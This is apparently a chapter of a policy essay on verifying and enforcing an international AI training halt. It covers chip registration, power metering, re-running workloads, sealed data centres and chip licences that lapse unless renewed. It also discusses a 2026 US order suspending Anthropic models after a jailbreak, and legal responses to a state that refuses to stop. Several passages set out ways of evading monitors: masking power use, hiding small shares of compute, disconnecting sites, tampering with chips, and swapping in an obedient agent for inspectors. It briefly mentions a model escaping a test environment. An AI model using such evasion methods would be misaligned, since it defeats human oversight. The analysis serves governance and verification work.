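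The monitoring itself had worked. On the day North Korea broke the seals on its fuel pond, the IAEA (2002) announced it. But seals and cameras can only warn other governments, not make them act. Once the inspectors had gone, even the warnings stopped, and Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* calls North Korea's later steps "totally unconfirmed". Governments still had nearly four years between the first broken seals and the nuclear test. By contrast, a state with 10,000 H100s that expelled its AI inspectors could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in 28 hours.

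### Finding out what the chips are doing

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would start by counting chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. Article V gives each party 120 days to register its clusters and requires it to update the register at least every 90 days. A party that wants to move chips must normally give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the Coalition Technical Body certifies their destruction, so nobody can hide chips by writing them off.

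Article VII(1) then requires continuous checks on how the chips at the declared sites are used. Article VII(2) states the aim of these checks, which is to ensure that the chips are not doing prohibited work such as large-scale training. The draft lists possible methods, from resident inspectors to devices on the chips, and lets the technical body choose among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examine these methods in more depth. The table gives the main options from both papers and how ready each one was at the time of writing.

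| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips, with cameras | Which chips are there and whether anyone moves them | Usable at once; long practice at nuclear sites |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | What employees know about hidden work | Usable soon; precedents in other fields, but uncertain results |
| Power and heat measurements | How hard the chips are working | Ordinary measurements, but no proven way to identify the work from them |
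| Network taps | What data passes between chips | Proposed; needs devices that both sides trust |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the operator described a job truthfully | Proposed; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Reporting by the chips | What a chip has computed, or where it is | Some security features on the market; not safe against a determined state |

Power measurements are the least intrusive of the technical methods, but they are easy to misread. A chip training a forbidden model may draw about as much power as one doing permitted work, and an operator who knows what the inspectors are looking for can alter its pattern of power use. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify work from power use alone if a state were trying to cheat. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors, because they could match known jobs to their power readings.

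Re-running work is more informative. The operator declares each job and keeps its code, data and regular checkpoints. Inspectors choose a segment between two checkpoints and repeat the computation on other machines, starting from the first. If the result matches the next checkpoint, the operator probably did what it declared. Repeating a small random sample takes much less computation than repeating everything. However, the same computation can give slightly different results on different runs, and an operator could design code or data to fool the check. Baker and colleagues list both among the problems that need work.

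The sampled jobs also have to account for nearly all of the site's computing time, because the MIRI draft's limits are so low. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling, needs about 280,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of that. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time to rule out a forbidden run in one month. An operator that hid only 1% each month would reach the ceiling in about four months, so inspectors also have to add up the unexplained hours over time. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.4% of one month's computing would be enough to reach the ceiling.

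Nuclear safeguards have a similar, familiar problem. Inspectors report "material unaccounted for" with a margin of error, and in a large plant, a small percentage error can hide enough material for a bomb. At a large data centre, a small error in estimating how efficiently the chips worked could hide a training run.

An easier approach is to hinder training while allowing inference. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. The MIRI draft would require smaller groups, because 128 H100s working alone could reach its ceiling in about 91 days.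 Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, since much of its computing is spent generating a model's attempts, which is inference.

Chips could eventually provide evidence of where they are and what they are running. A chip might prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, because a distant chip can't reply as fast as a nearby one. But the reply depends on a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Another idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips.

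Few of these technical methods have had a realistic test. Baker and colleagues write that many "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect the methods on and around the chips to remain open to evasion until research progresses substantially. In the notes to the MIRI draft, published later in 2025, Scher and colleagues write that they know of no significant recent progress on mechanisms built into chips, and that they still think versions able to resist a capable state are two to five years away. Scher and Thiergart are nevertheless hopeful about verification as a whole, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology.

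These checks work only at sites that inspectors know about and, as at Yongbyon, even careful monitoring of declared buildings would not reveal a programme somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a covert operator could spread a training run over many modest sites. Their example of a site that might be part of such a run has 5,000 chips. Finding chips sold before the treaty would still depend heavily on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

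### Confirming that the machines are off

A complete shutdown is much easier to verify, because inspectors don't have to interpret what the chips are doing. An H100 can use about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use 7 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the operator turns them off, the drop is obvious on an electricity meter. Inspectors can then disconnect the supply to each row of machines, seal the switches, install cameras and count the chips on regular visits. The IAEA did the same kind of work at Yongbyon and does it routinely today. Scher and colleagues cite figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

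The seals need to be on the racks or their individual power supplies, because a meter for the whole building would not be enough. If the lights, ventilation and offices used 100 kilowatts and inspectors couldn't tell what each part of that power was for, it could hide about 140 H100s, which would reach the draft's training limit in 83 days.

An inspector would find it easier to confirm a stop at a data centre than at a small biology laboratory, because thousands of AI chips can't do useful work without drawing a lot of power and producing a lot of heat. The laboratory may look the same whether its staff stopped work a month ago or went home an hour ago, and an inspector could learn little about its experiments from its electricity bill.

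Past activity is harder to verify at a data centre than at a nuclear site. Plutonium extraction leaves waste that inspectors can analyse years later, which is how the IAEA discovered the problem with North Korea's declaration. A chip that finished a training run last month looks like any other chip, and an operator can delete the logs. If the cameras fail for a week, inspectors may never learn what happened in that time. Inspectors therefore have to monitor a halted data centre continuously, and the treaty should specify the consequences of a gap. A sensible rule would treat an unexplained gap as a possible breach, since otherwise the operator could stage a power cut to hide activity.

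Sealing the chips also does not affect copies of the model elsewhere. Inspectors would have to search storage systems and network records for those copies, which is far more intrusive than watching a meter.

The simple methods also fail if the order leaves part of the site running. Halting one training run while customers keep using the company's models spares the host state a lot of disruption, but inspectors then have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work, and the methods for doing so are immature. Until they improve, drafters will often have to choose between a narrow halt that is hard to verify and a broad one that is more disruptive to the host. If an operator can put its permitted services on separate machines with restricted connections, inspectors could seal the other machines.

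### The fear of espionage

Governments have good reason to worry about what inspectors might take away. A frontier model's weights would be valuable to a competitor, and a data centre may also hold private messages, company records or military plans. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chinese and American officials would surely remember this if they were asked to admit each other's inspectors to a data centre.

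The IAEA deals with the problem partly through secrecy rules. Its staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets, and the standard safeguards agreement bars the agency from passing what it learns to other states, with narrow exceptions such as necessary reports to the Board. A host can reject individual inspectors, send its own officials along on inspections, and keep especially sensitive designs on its premises for the agency to examine there. The Additional Protocol also allows managed access, which lets a host protect commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still resolve their questions.

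The MIRI draft is much weaker on this point, because Article X gives unfiltered information to the United States and China, the two countries with the most to gain from each other's AI secrets. Unfiltered sharing may reassure two governments that don't trust an international agency to interpret the evidence. But if drafters want hosts to allow close inspection, they should at least exempt model weights, source code and customer data from it.

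Technical safeguards could reduce the need to trust the inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose re-running work on small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure, so that the host knows its data can't leak and the inspectors know the results are genuine. Network taps could similarly analyse traffic inside a sealed device and report only whether it matched the declared work. But the device itself has to be trustworthy. A tap that sees everything passing between the chips would be very useful for spying if its supplier had hidden a weakness in it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that both sides vet such devices thoroughly. They also advise caution with any verification mechanism that can turn chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

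Article VII(5) of the MIRI draft would also let sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues have military and intelligence data centres in mind, and they acknowledge that other parties might find the unequal treatment unfair. This is risky in practice, because a government that wanted to hide a training run would put it where inspectors see least, and automated monitoring still needs years of research.

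The host has much less reason to object to inspection when a site is fully switched off. The chips are not processing secrets, the disks can remain encrypted, and inspectors can check seals and meters without reading any code. A military data centre could admit them under escort, cover its equipment labels and still let them confirm that no rack had power. Governments that refuse to let foreigners examine a running AI system might accept this, so a treaty should give inspectors a separate and stronger right of access to halted sites.

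## Carrying out the stop and allowing a restart

Before inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off, either the host state must order its own company to stop or people outside the country must use a switch in the hardware, unless someone enters by force. The American government gave such an order in June 2026, and the company obeyed within hours. Hardware switches that outsiders could rely on against an unwilling state are still years away.

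### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that, "until further notice", it needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that he gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

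The order applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which it published when access returned. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
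| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about 19.

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic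 complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company later reported that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Commerce has not published evidence that would let outsiders check the company's account.

### A doubtful legal power that worked anyway

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions of export control law that Lutnick relied on in his letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

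Neither provision obviously covers a person typing questions into a chatbot. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from the model as a release of its technology. Mayer Brown adds that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that a bill before Congress would grant the power the letter already relied on. The military intelligence rule also concerns only particular countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country.

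Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible. No court settled the matter. Legion, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that it dropped the case after the government withdrew the order.

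Despite the legal doubts, Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, while publicly disagreeing with it. It was facing criminal penalties and had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, so defiance would have been extremely risky. A government evidently has a lot of power over a company based in its territory, even when the company has a respectable argument that an order is unlawful.

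Export control is still a poor tool for carrying out a treaty duty. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American users would have kept access to the models, and the order did not require the company to stop training. To honour an order to stop, a host state needs a statute that covers training runs, internal use and copies of the weights, regardless of who the users are. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. A clear law also leaves a company less to litigate when an order arrives.

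*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so for a time. Such a request is quick and needs no legal power, but another state could hardly rely on it because the company can refuse.

### Users abroad

Customers in other countries lost access to the models and had no say in the decision. *The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the models were just as unavailable in the United States as in France, Britain or Japan, and argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. This is probably right, but it would not help a European company whose work had stopped. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. CEPA,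 a Washington think tank, says the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans.

The episode is encouraging evidence that a stop can be carried out, but it provides almost no evidence about the politics of a treaty right to interrupt. The host state wanted this stop, and foreigners suffered from it. Under a treaty, foreign states would often be the ones requesting a stop, and the host government might regard the model as a national asset. The events in June do not show that Washington would give Anthropic the same order at Beijing's request.

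### Shutdown powers in the EU and Britain

The European Commission has a more orderly version of the power Lutnick used. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model or to take milder steps, such as reducing a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

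A treaty could borrow the binding commitments and the court from this procedure. The dialogue, however, suits a risk that develops over months. The Act also generally does not cover development work before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore do little about a dangerous training run, even one in Europe.

In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a national AI "kill switch" (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The objection quoted in the title is that superintelligences built in the United States would overrun Britain anyway. This is a fair point against relying on a national switch, since most frontier models run elsewhere, but it is also an argument for an agreement with the United States. If Britain joined such an agreement, it would still need a domestic shutdown power.

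### A shutdown that a treaty ordered

Lithuania closed a major industrial plant, the Ignalina nuclear power station, to comply with a treaty. The station had two Soviet-built reactors of the same general type as those at Chernobyl, and existing EU members insisted on their closure as a condition of Lithuania's entry. Protocol 4 to the accession treaty, which Lithuania signed in April 2003, required it to close the first reactor before 2005 and the second by the end of 2009. Lithuania shut them down on 31 December 2004 and 31 December 2009.

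By the second date the closure was very unpopular. The plant supplied most of the country's electricity, and in an October 2008 referendum about nine in ten voters wanted to keep it running longer. Turnout fell short of the required half, so the result had no legal force. The government had also asked for more time without success, but it still closed the reactor on schedule.

The protocol acknowledged that the cost of closing the plant was out of proportion to Lithuania's size and wealth. It promised €285 million in compensation for 2004 to 2006 and further help after that. Payments have continued for decades because dismantling a nuclear plant takes so long, and €552 million was set aside for 2021 to 2027.

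Ignalina shows that a state will carry out an unpopular duty to stop if it gets enough in return. Several features made this easier than stopping an AI system would be. The treaty named the reactors and the closure dates, so nobody had to make an accusation or win a vote. Lithuania had years to prepare and could import electricity afterwards, and EU membership was worth far more to it than two ageing reactors. The closure was also permanent, so nobody had to argue about when to restart. For foreseeable closures, such as moving chips out of small sites into monitored ones, an AI treaty could likewise fix the dates and payments in an annex. An emergency halt can't come with six years' notice, but states could still agree on the compensation in advance in the treaty.

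### A switch in the chips

If the host state might refuse to order a stop, outsiders could have their own way to stop the chips. The simplest is remote deactivation, in which an authorised body sends the chips a signed command to shut down. If the command arrives, the chips stop almost at once. But an owner who expects it can disconnect the site from outside networks and continue the training run.

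A licence that lapses avoids this problem because the chips stop when they hear nothing. It could work like this:

1. Shortly before its licence runs out, a chip produces a random number and passes it to the bodies that issue licences.
2. Each body that agrees to a renewal signs the number with a secret digital key.
3. The chip checks the signatures using matching public keys that its manufacturer installed. If there are enough valid ones, it runs for another fixed period.
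4. If there aren't, it stops or slows to a crawl.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip does not need to be online, because someone could carry the codes in and out by hand, which would matter to a military site.

Drafters then have to choose how many states must sign a renewal. If *n* states hold keys and *k* must sign, a stop requires *n* − *k* + 1 states to refuse.

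| Signatures needed | States that must refuse to stop the chips | States that can keep the chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Both | Either one |
| 2 of 2 | Either one | Both together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 4 of 5 | Any two | Any four |

If the United States and China are the only key holders, neither available rule is attractive. If one signature is enough to renew a licence, each country can license its own chips indefinitely, and the switch is useless against it. If renewal takes both signatures, either country can turn off every AI chip the scheme covers. Adding key holders helps. Under a three-of-five rule, a host state that always signs for itself needs two other signatures to keep its chips on, and states that want them off need three of the other four to refuse. Choosing the rule is as political as choosing a council's voting rule,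 but the chips carry out the result automatically.

The length of the licence matters just as much. With a 30-day licence, chips would keep running for 15 days on average after the key holders decided to stop them. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit about 13 times in that period. A one-day licence would be short enough, but a day's failure at the licensing bodies would then stop the chips at every hospital and bank that used them. A sensible compromise would be short licences for large clusters and long licences for small ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s takes 12 days to reach the limit, so a one-week licence would be short enough.

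A mutual switch goes further by giving each rival control over the other's chips. This could deter misuse, because a government that misused its switch would expect to lose its own chips in return. Deterrence works only if both sides have about as much to lose. A mutual switch could also be dangerous in a crisis. If war seemed likely, each government might want to turn off the other's data centres first, particularly if their armed forces had come to depend on AI. Requiring the signatures of neutral states for a shutdown would make such a first strike much harder.

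### Why nobody can rely on the switches yet

Scher and colleagues estimated that chip mechanisms that could resist a capable state were still two to five years away. Kill switches for a whole data centre are ready sooner, but the host state can have someone on site bypass them.

Even finished designs would take time to spread, because chips already in use would lack them. If the world's computing capacity grew tenfold in two years, as in the forecasts that Barnett and colleagues cite, and every new chip had a switch, the old chips would then make up a tenth of the total. That tenth would equal the world's entire capacity at the start. A moratorium on chip production would make this worse, since it would leave the world with only chips without a switch. Governments that want both policies would have to retrofit the old chips or keep them under physical inspection.

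Both the chips and the signing keys are open to attack. A host state with good laboratories could open a chip, disturb its power supply as it checks a signature, or replace the checking software. A method that defeats one chip may defeat every chip of that model, whereas breaking the seal on one rack doesn't help with the next. A thief who stole enough signing keys could shut down data centres in many countries at once, or keep a forbidden cluster running. Requiring several signatures protects against one stolen key, but not against a flaw in the chip.

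Chinese suspicion of such devices is already public. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking devices in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that the company should never build such features.

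Reber compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that kept a way in for the government. The comparison is good in one respect, because in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption and defeat the government's access, and the scheme soon failed. A multi-state licence differs from Clipper because no single government would control it and every party could examine the design. Nvidia is also defending its sales, since Chinese customers would be foolish to buy a chip that the American government alone could turn off. An open licensing system would not fully reassure China, which would have to trust that an American company hadn't hidden another switch besides the agreed one. China would also have to put the same mechanism in its own chips.

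As of October 2026, no government appears to have an agreed way to switch off AI chips in another country. The June order did not need one, because Anthropic controlled access to its models and could disable them in software. Chips that could be switched off from abroad would add little when a company is obeying its government, but they would matter when the company and its government both want to continue.

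### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal would build the restraint into the AI system. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. States would agree on the treaty's text, and each would build its agents to follow it. An agent ordered to break into another country's power grid, for example, would refuse if the treaty banned such attacks.

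This approach is appealing because a government's promise would partly enforce itself. A state could show its rivals that its agents were incapable of certain acts without letting them inspect all its instructions. The article also suggests that treaties could require some actions as well as forbid others. A drafter might therefore require agents to stop working when they receive a properly signed order, or to refuse to help engineers prepare a forbidden training run.

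The article leaves aside agents that private companies deploy, which is a large gap because companies build and run most advanced AI. It treats the idea as a research programme with open technical and legal questions. One is how an agent should interpret a treaty. It could apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal to settle disputes. Another is who should be responsible for an agent's actions. The article proposes that a state should answer for what its treaty-following agents do, so that it can't blame the software for a breach.

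Reliability is a harder problem. Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the Amazon researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards within days of its release. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. A government would also have much more power over its own agent than Amazon's researchers had over Fable. A government that holds the weights can train the refusals away, or show inspectors an obedient agent while using another elsewhere, so other states would still have to verify which model was running.

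A careful government could also split a forbidden project into tasks that each look lawful. One agent might order chips, another prepare data and a third manage a small cluster, and none might have enough information to recognise the breach. Treaty-following agents could reduce accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to organise, but they would not replace the power to turn off the machines, which is needed most when an agent no longer behaves as its developer intended.

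### Conditions for a restart

An interruption is supposed to end, and the June episode shows how that can go wrong. Lutnick's order gave a procedure for applying for licences but no conditions for ending the restriction. Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy officials by meeting with them.

Anthropic eventually satisfied the government partly by training an additional safety filter, which by the company's own figures blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a continuing drawback of the restart for the public.

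*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with the government on how it releases future ones. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, not peace treaty* points out that the specific terms remain undisclosed. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

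The body that orders a stop should state the restart conditions in the order itself or, in an emergency, within a few days, and share them with every party that has a vote. Secret conditions may be tolerable between a government and its own company, but if states used them with each other, a country that had asked for a halt couldn't tell whether the host had fixed the problem or had simply lost patience.

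The conditions also have to be achievable. If a jailbreak prompted the stop, the test for restarting can't be "no jailbreaks", since no developer could meet it. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The four criteria are sensible, but companies that write such a scale have an interest in low scores, so a treaty body should set its own.

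A halted training run needs different conditions, because the unfinished model has no users. Inspectors might require an account of all the computing used so far, secure storage for the checkpoints, and tests of the latest one. If the run was stopped after the model escaped from a test environment, the developer should have to repair the environment and let outsiders try to break it.

A restart can happen in stages. Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls completely, and a treaty could formalise this approach. Trusted testers might get access first, then a limited number of customers, then everybody, with a fixed period between stages. This gives the supervising body a chance to notice a failed repair while few people are exposed to it. It also gives the developer some income, which reduces the pressure to restart too early.

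### Review and payment for mistakes

The official who stopped the models in June also decided when they could return. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. An emergency order can reasonably skip such a review at the start, but someone other than its author should examine it soon afterwards.

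A court may be too slow to rule before a stop ends. Legion filed its case 11 days into the suspension, and the controls ended a week later. A treaty tribunal should therefore be able to finish a case after the restart, since its ruling would still determine who pays and whether the same grounds can justify another stop. The machines should normally stay off while it deliberates, because developers would appeal immediately if an appeal suspended the order.

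The law of the sea has a useful rule on mistaken boardings. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign vessel on certain suspicions, such as piracy. If the suspicions prove unfounded and the vessel did nothing to justify them, its owners are entitled to compensation for any loss or damage, even if the boarding state acted in good faith. The 2005 protocol on unlawful acts at sea contains a similar rule for searches.

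Applied to AI, this would compensate a developer whose cluster was halted on suspicion but turned out to be running weather forecasts. The cost of idle hardware would be manageable. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a cluster of 10,000 chips costs about $310 million. If the chips last four years, they lose about $210,000 in value each day, so a mistaken 30-day halt would waste roughly $6.4 million. For 100,000 chips, it would waste about $64 million.

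Lost business could cost far more and would be much harder to measure. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's lawsuit called its losses "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that a company can't recover ground lost while a model is unavailable. If a treaty promised to repay all such losses to every customer in every country, halting a popular service would be unaffordable. Drafters could limit compensation to direct costs, such as idle chips, staff and customer refunds, and route it through the host state.

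Who pays for a stop affects whether any state will request one. States are already reluctant to request chemical weapons inspections, and a government that risked a bill of $64 million would be even more reluctant. A common fund, to which parties contribute according to their computing capacity, would remove that worry by covering honest mistakes. The accuser should pay if the tribunal finds that it acted in bad faith. A developer that hid records or moved chips without notice should get no compensation, even if its training run proves lawful, because it created the suspicion.

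## Responding to a refusal without force

A host state may refuse an order to stop even if the treaty offers it a review and compensation for mistakes. Other governments can then respond without force, with measures ranging from a formal finding of breach to a ban on selling chips to the host. Iran's nuclear programme is the longest test of such measures. Since 2006, outsiders have tried to halt it with sanctions, a negotiated deal, inspections and eventually bombing.

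### From a finding of breach to a court order

A formal finding that the host broke the treaty gives other governments a common reason to act, though it doesn't shut down any machines. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can follow a finding by demanding more monitoring, requiring the host to give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending force, unless the United States or China objects. Article XII also lets individual parties act themselves. Before resorting to sabotage or attack, a party should normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft doesn't require a Council vote for any of these steps.

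Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can also suspend the treaty towards the host after a material breach, if they all agree. One party may act alone if the breach specially affected it, or if a material breach by any party radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example of the second case, and a ban on large training runs is similar. But a state that suspended the ban could start its own large runs, leading to the race the treaty is meant to prevent. Drafters should instead list benefits that the others can withdraw, such as votes, chip purchases and access to shared computing, and keep the training limits in force.

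A state can also go to court if the host has agreed to the court's jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can act within a day. On 2 March 1999, Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The Court issued an order the next day, but Arizona executed him that same day. The Court did not rule until 2001 that such orders are binding. A government determined to finish a training run could likewise ignore an order and argue about it afterwards.

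### Countermeasures

A state may cancel a summit or refuse to sell chips without any legal excuse, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. A countermeasure, by contrast, is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing the reserves of the host's central bank or closing airports to airlines that have treaty rights to land there. International law excuses it because the other state broke the law first.

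The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the main rules. They are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of customary law. A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has committed a breach, and only to make it comply. A state that takes them over a breach that did not occur is itself breaking the law. The accusing state must first call on the host to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. As far as possible, it must choose reversible measures, so it may freeze money, for example, but not spend it. Countermeasures can never include the threat or use of force or violate fundamental human rights, and they must end once the host complies.

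Countermeasures must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered", in the words of the International Law Commission. For example, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams together on the Danube, and Hungary later abandoned its part. Czechoslovakia responded in 1992 by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own side. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that taking most of a shared river was a disproportionate response.

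Proportionality is harder to judge for AI because the injury may be a risk of harm rather than harm that has already occurred. A government that fears extinction would regard almost any economic penalty as proportionate to a forbidden training run, while the state hosting the run would call it a technical violation. A treaty could reduce such disputes by listing the penalties for each kind of breach in advance.

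A remote shutdown of the host's chips might qualify as a countermeasure if it broke nothing and the host could restart the machines afterwards. Deleting the model's weights would not qualify, at least if no copy survived. Following the notice rule would undermine the shutdown, since a host with any warning would disconnect the site. The British Attorney General argued in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion need not always give notice, and a government could make a similar argument about a secret training run. It would be safer to settle in the treaty whether notice is required.

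Countermeasures are no use against a state that never joined, at least for breaking a training limit, because it made no promise to break.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity can excuse an unlawful act even when the other state has done nothing wrong, which makes it attractive to a government worried about an AI project in a non-party state. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that contributed to the danger can't use the plea, and it can't excuse aggression by any state.

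The Commission's best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The oil was already washing ashore, the crew had left and the ship was beyond saving. A working data centre in a foreign country, by contrast, has staff inside and holds a valuable model, and the host government would protest strongly.

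Hungary also pleaded necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened its environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that necessity exists in customary law but rejected the plea, partly because the dangers were uncertain and not imminent. A government trying to stop a half-trained model would face the same problem, since experts disagree about whether such models are dangerous and when they might become so. It would have a better case if the model had already escaped its developer's control. A government with its own frontier programme would also struggle to show that it hadn't contributed to the danger.

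### When every party is wronged

A forbidden training run may threaten all the parties equally. The Commission's articles treat every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, which suggests that any party to an AI treaty could take countermeasures against a host that refused to stop.

The right to take countermeasures is less certain if the treaty merely protects a shared interest. Any party may then demand that the host end its breach, but Article 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leaves open whether a state that isn't itself injured may take countermeasures. State practice is moving towards allowing them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many governments that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves. Drafters can avoid the dispute by stating in the treaty that refusing a valid order injures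 every party. They should also require the parties to coordinate, because fifty countermeasures could each be proportionate but excessive together.

### The bargain with Iran

In 2006, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. This is about as close as the Council has come to ordering a state to interrupt a technology programme. Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, going from a few hundred at most in mid-2006 to about 19,000 by 2015.

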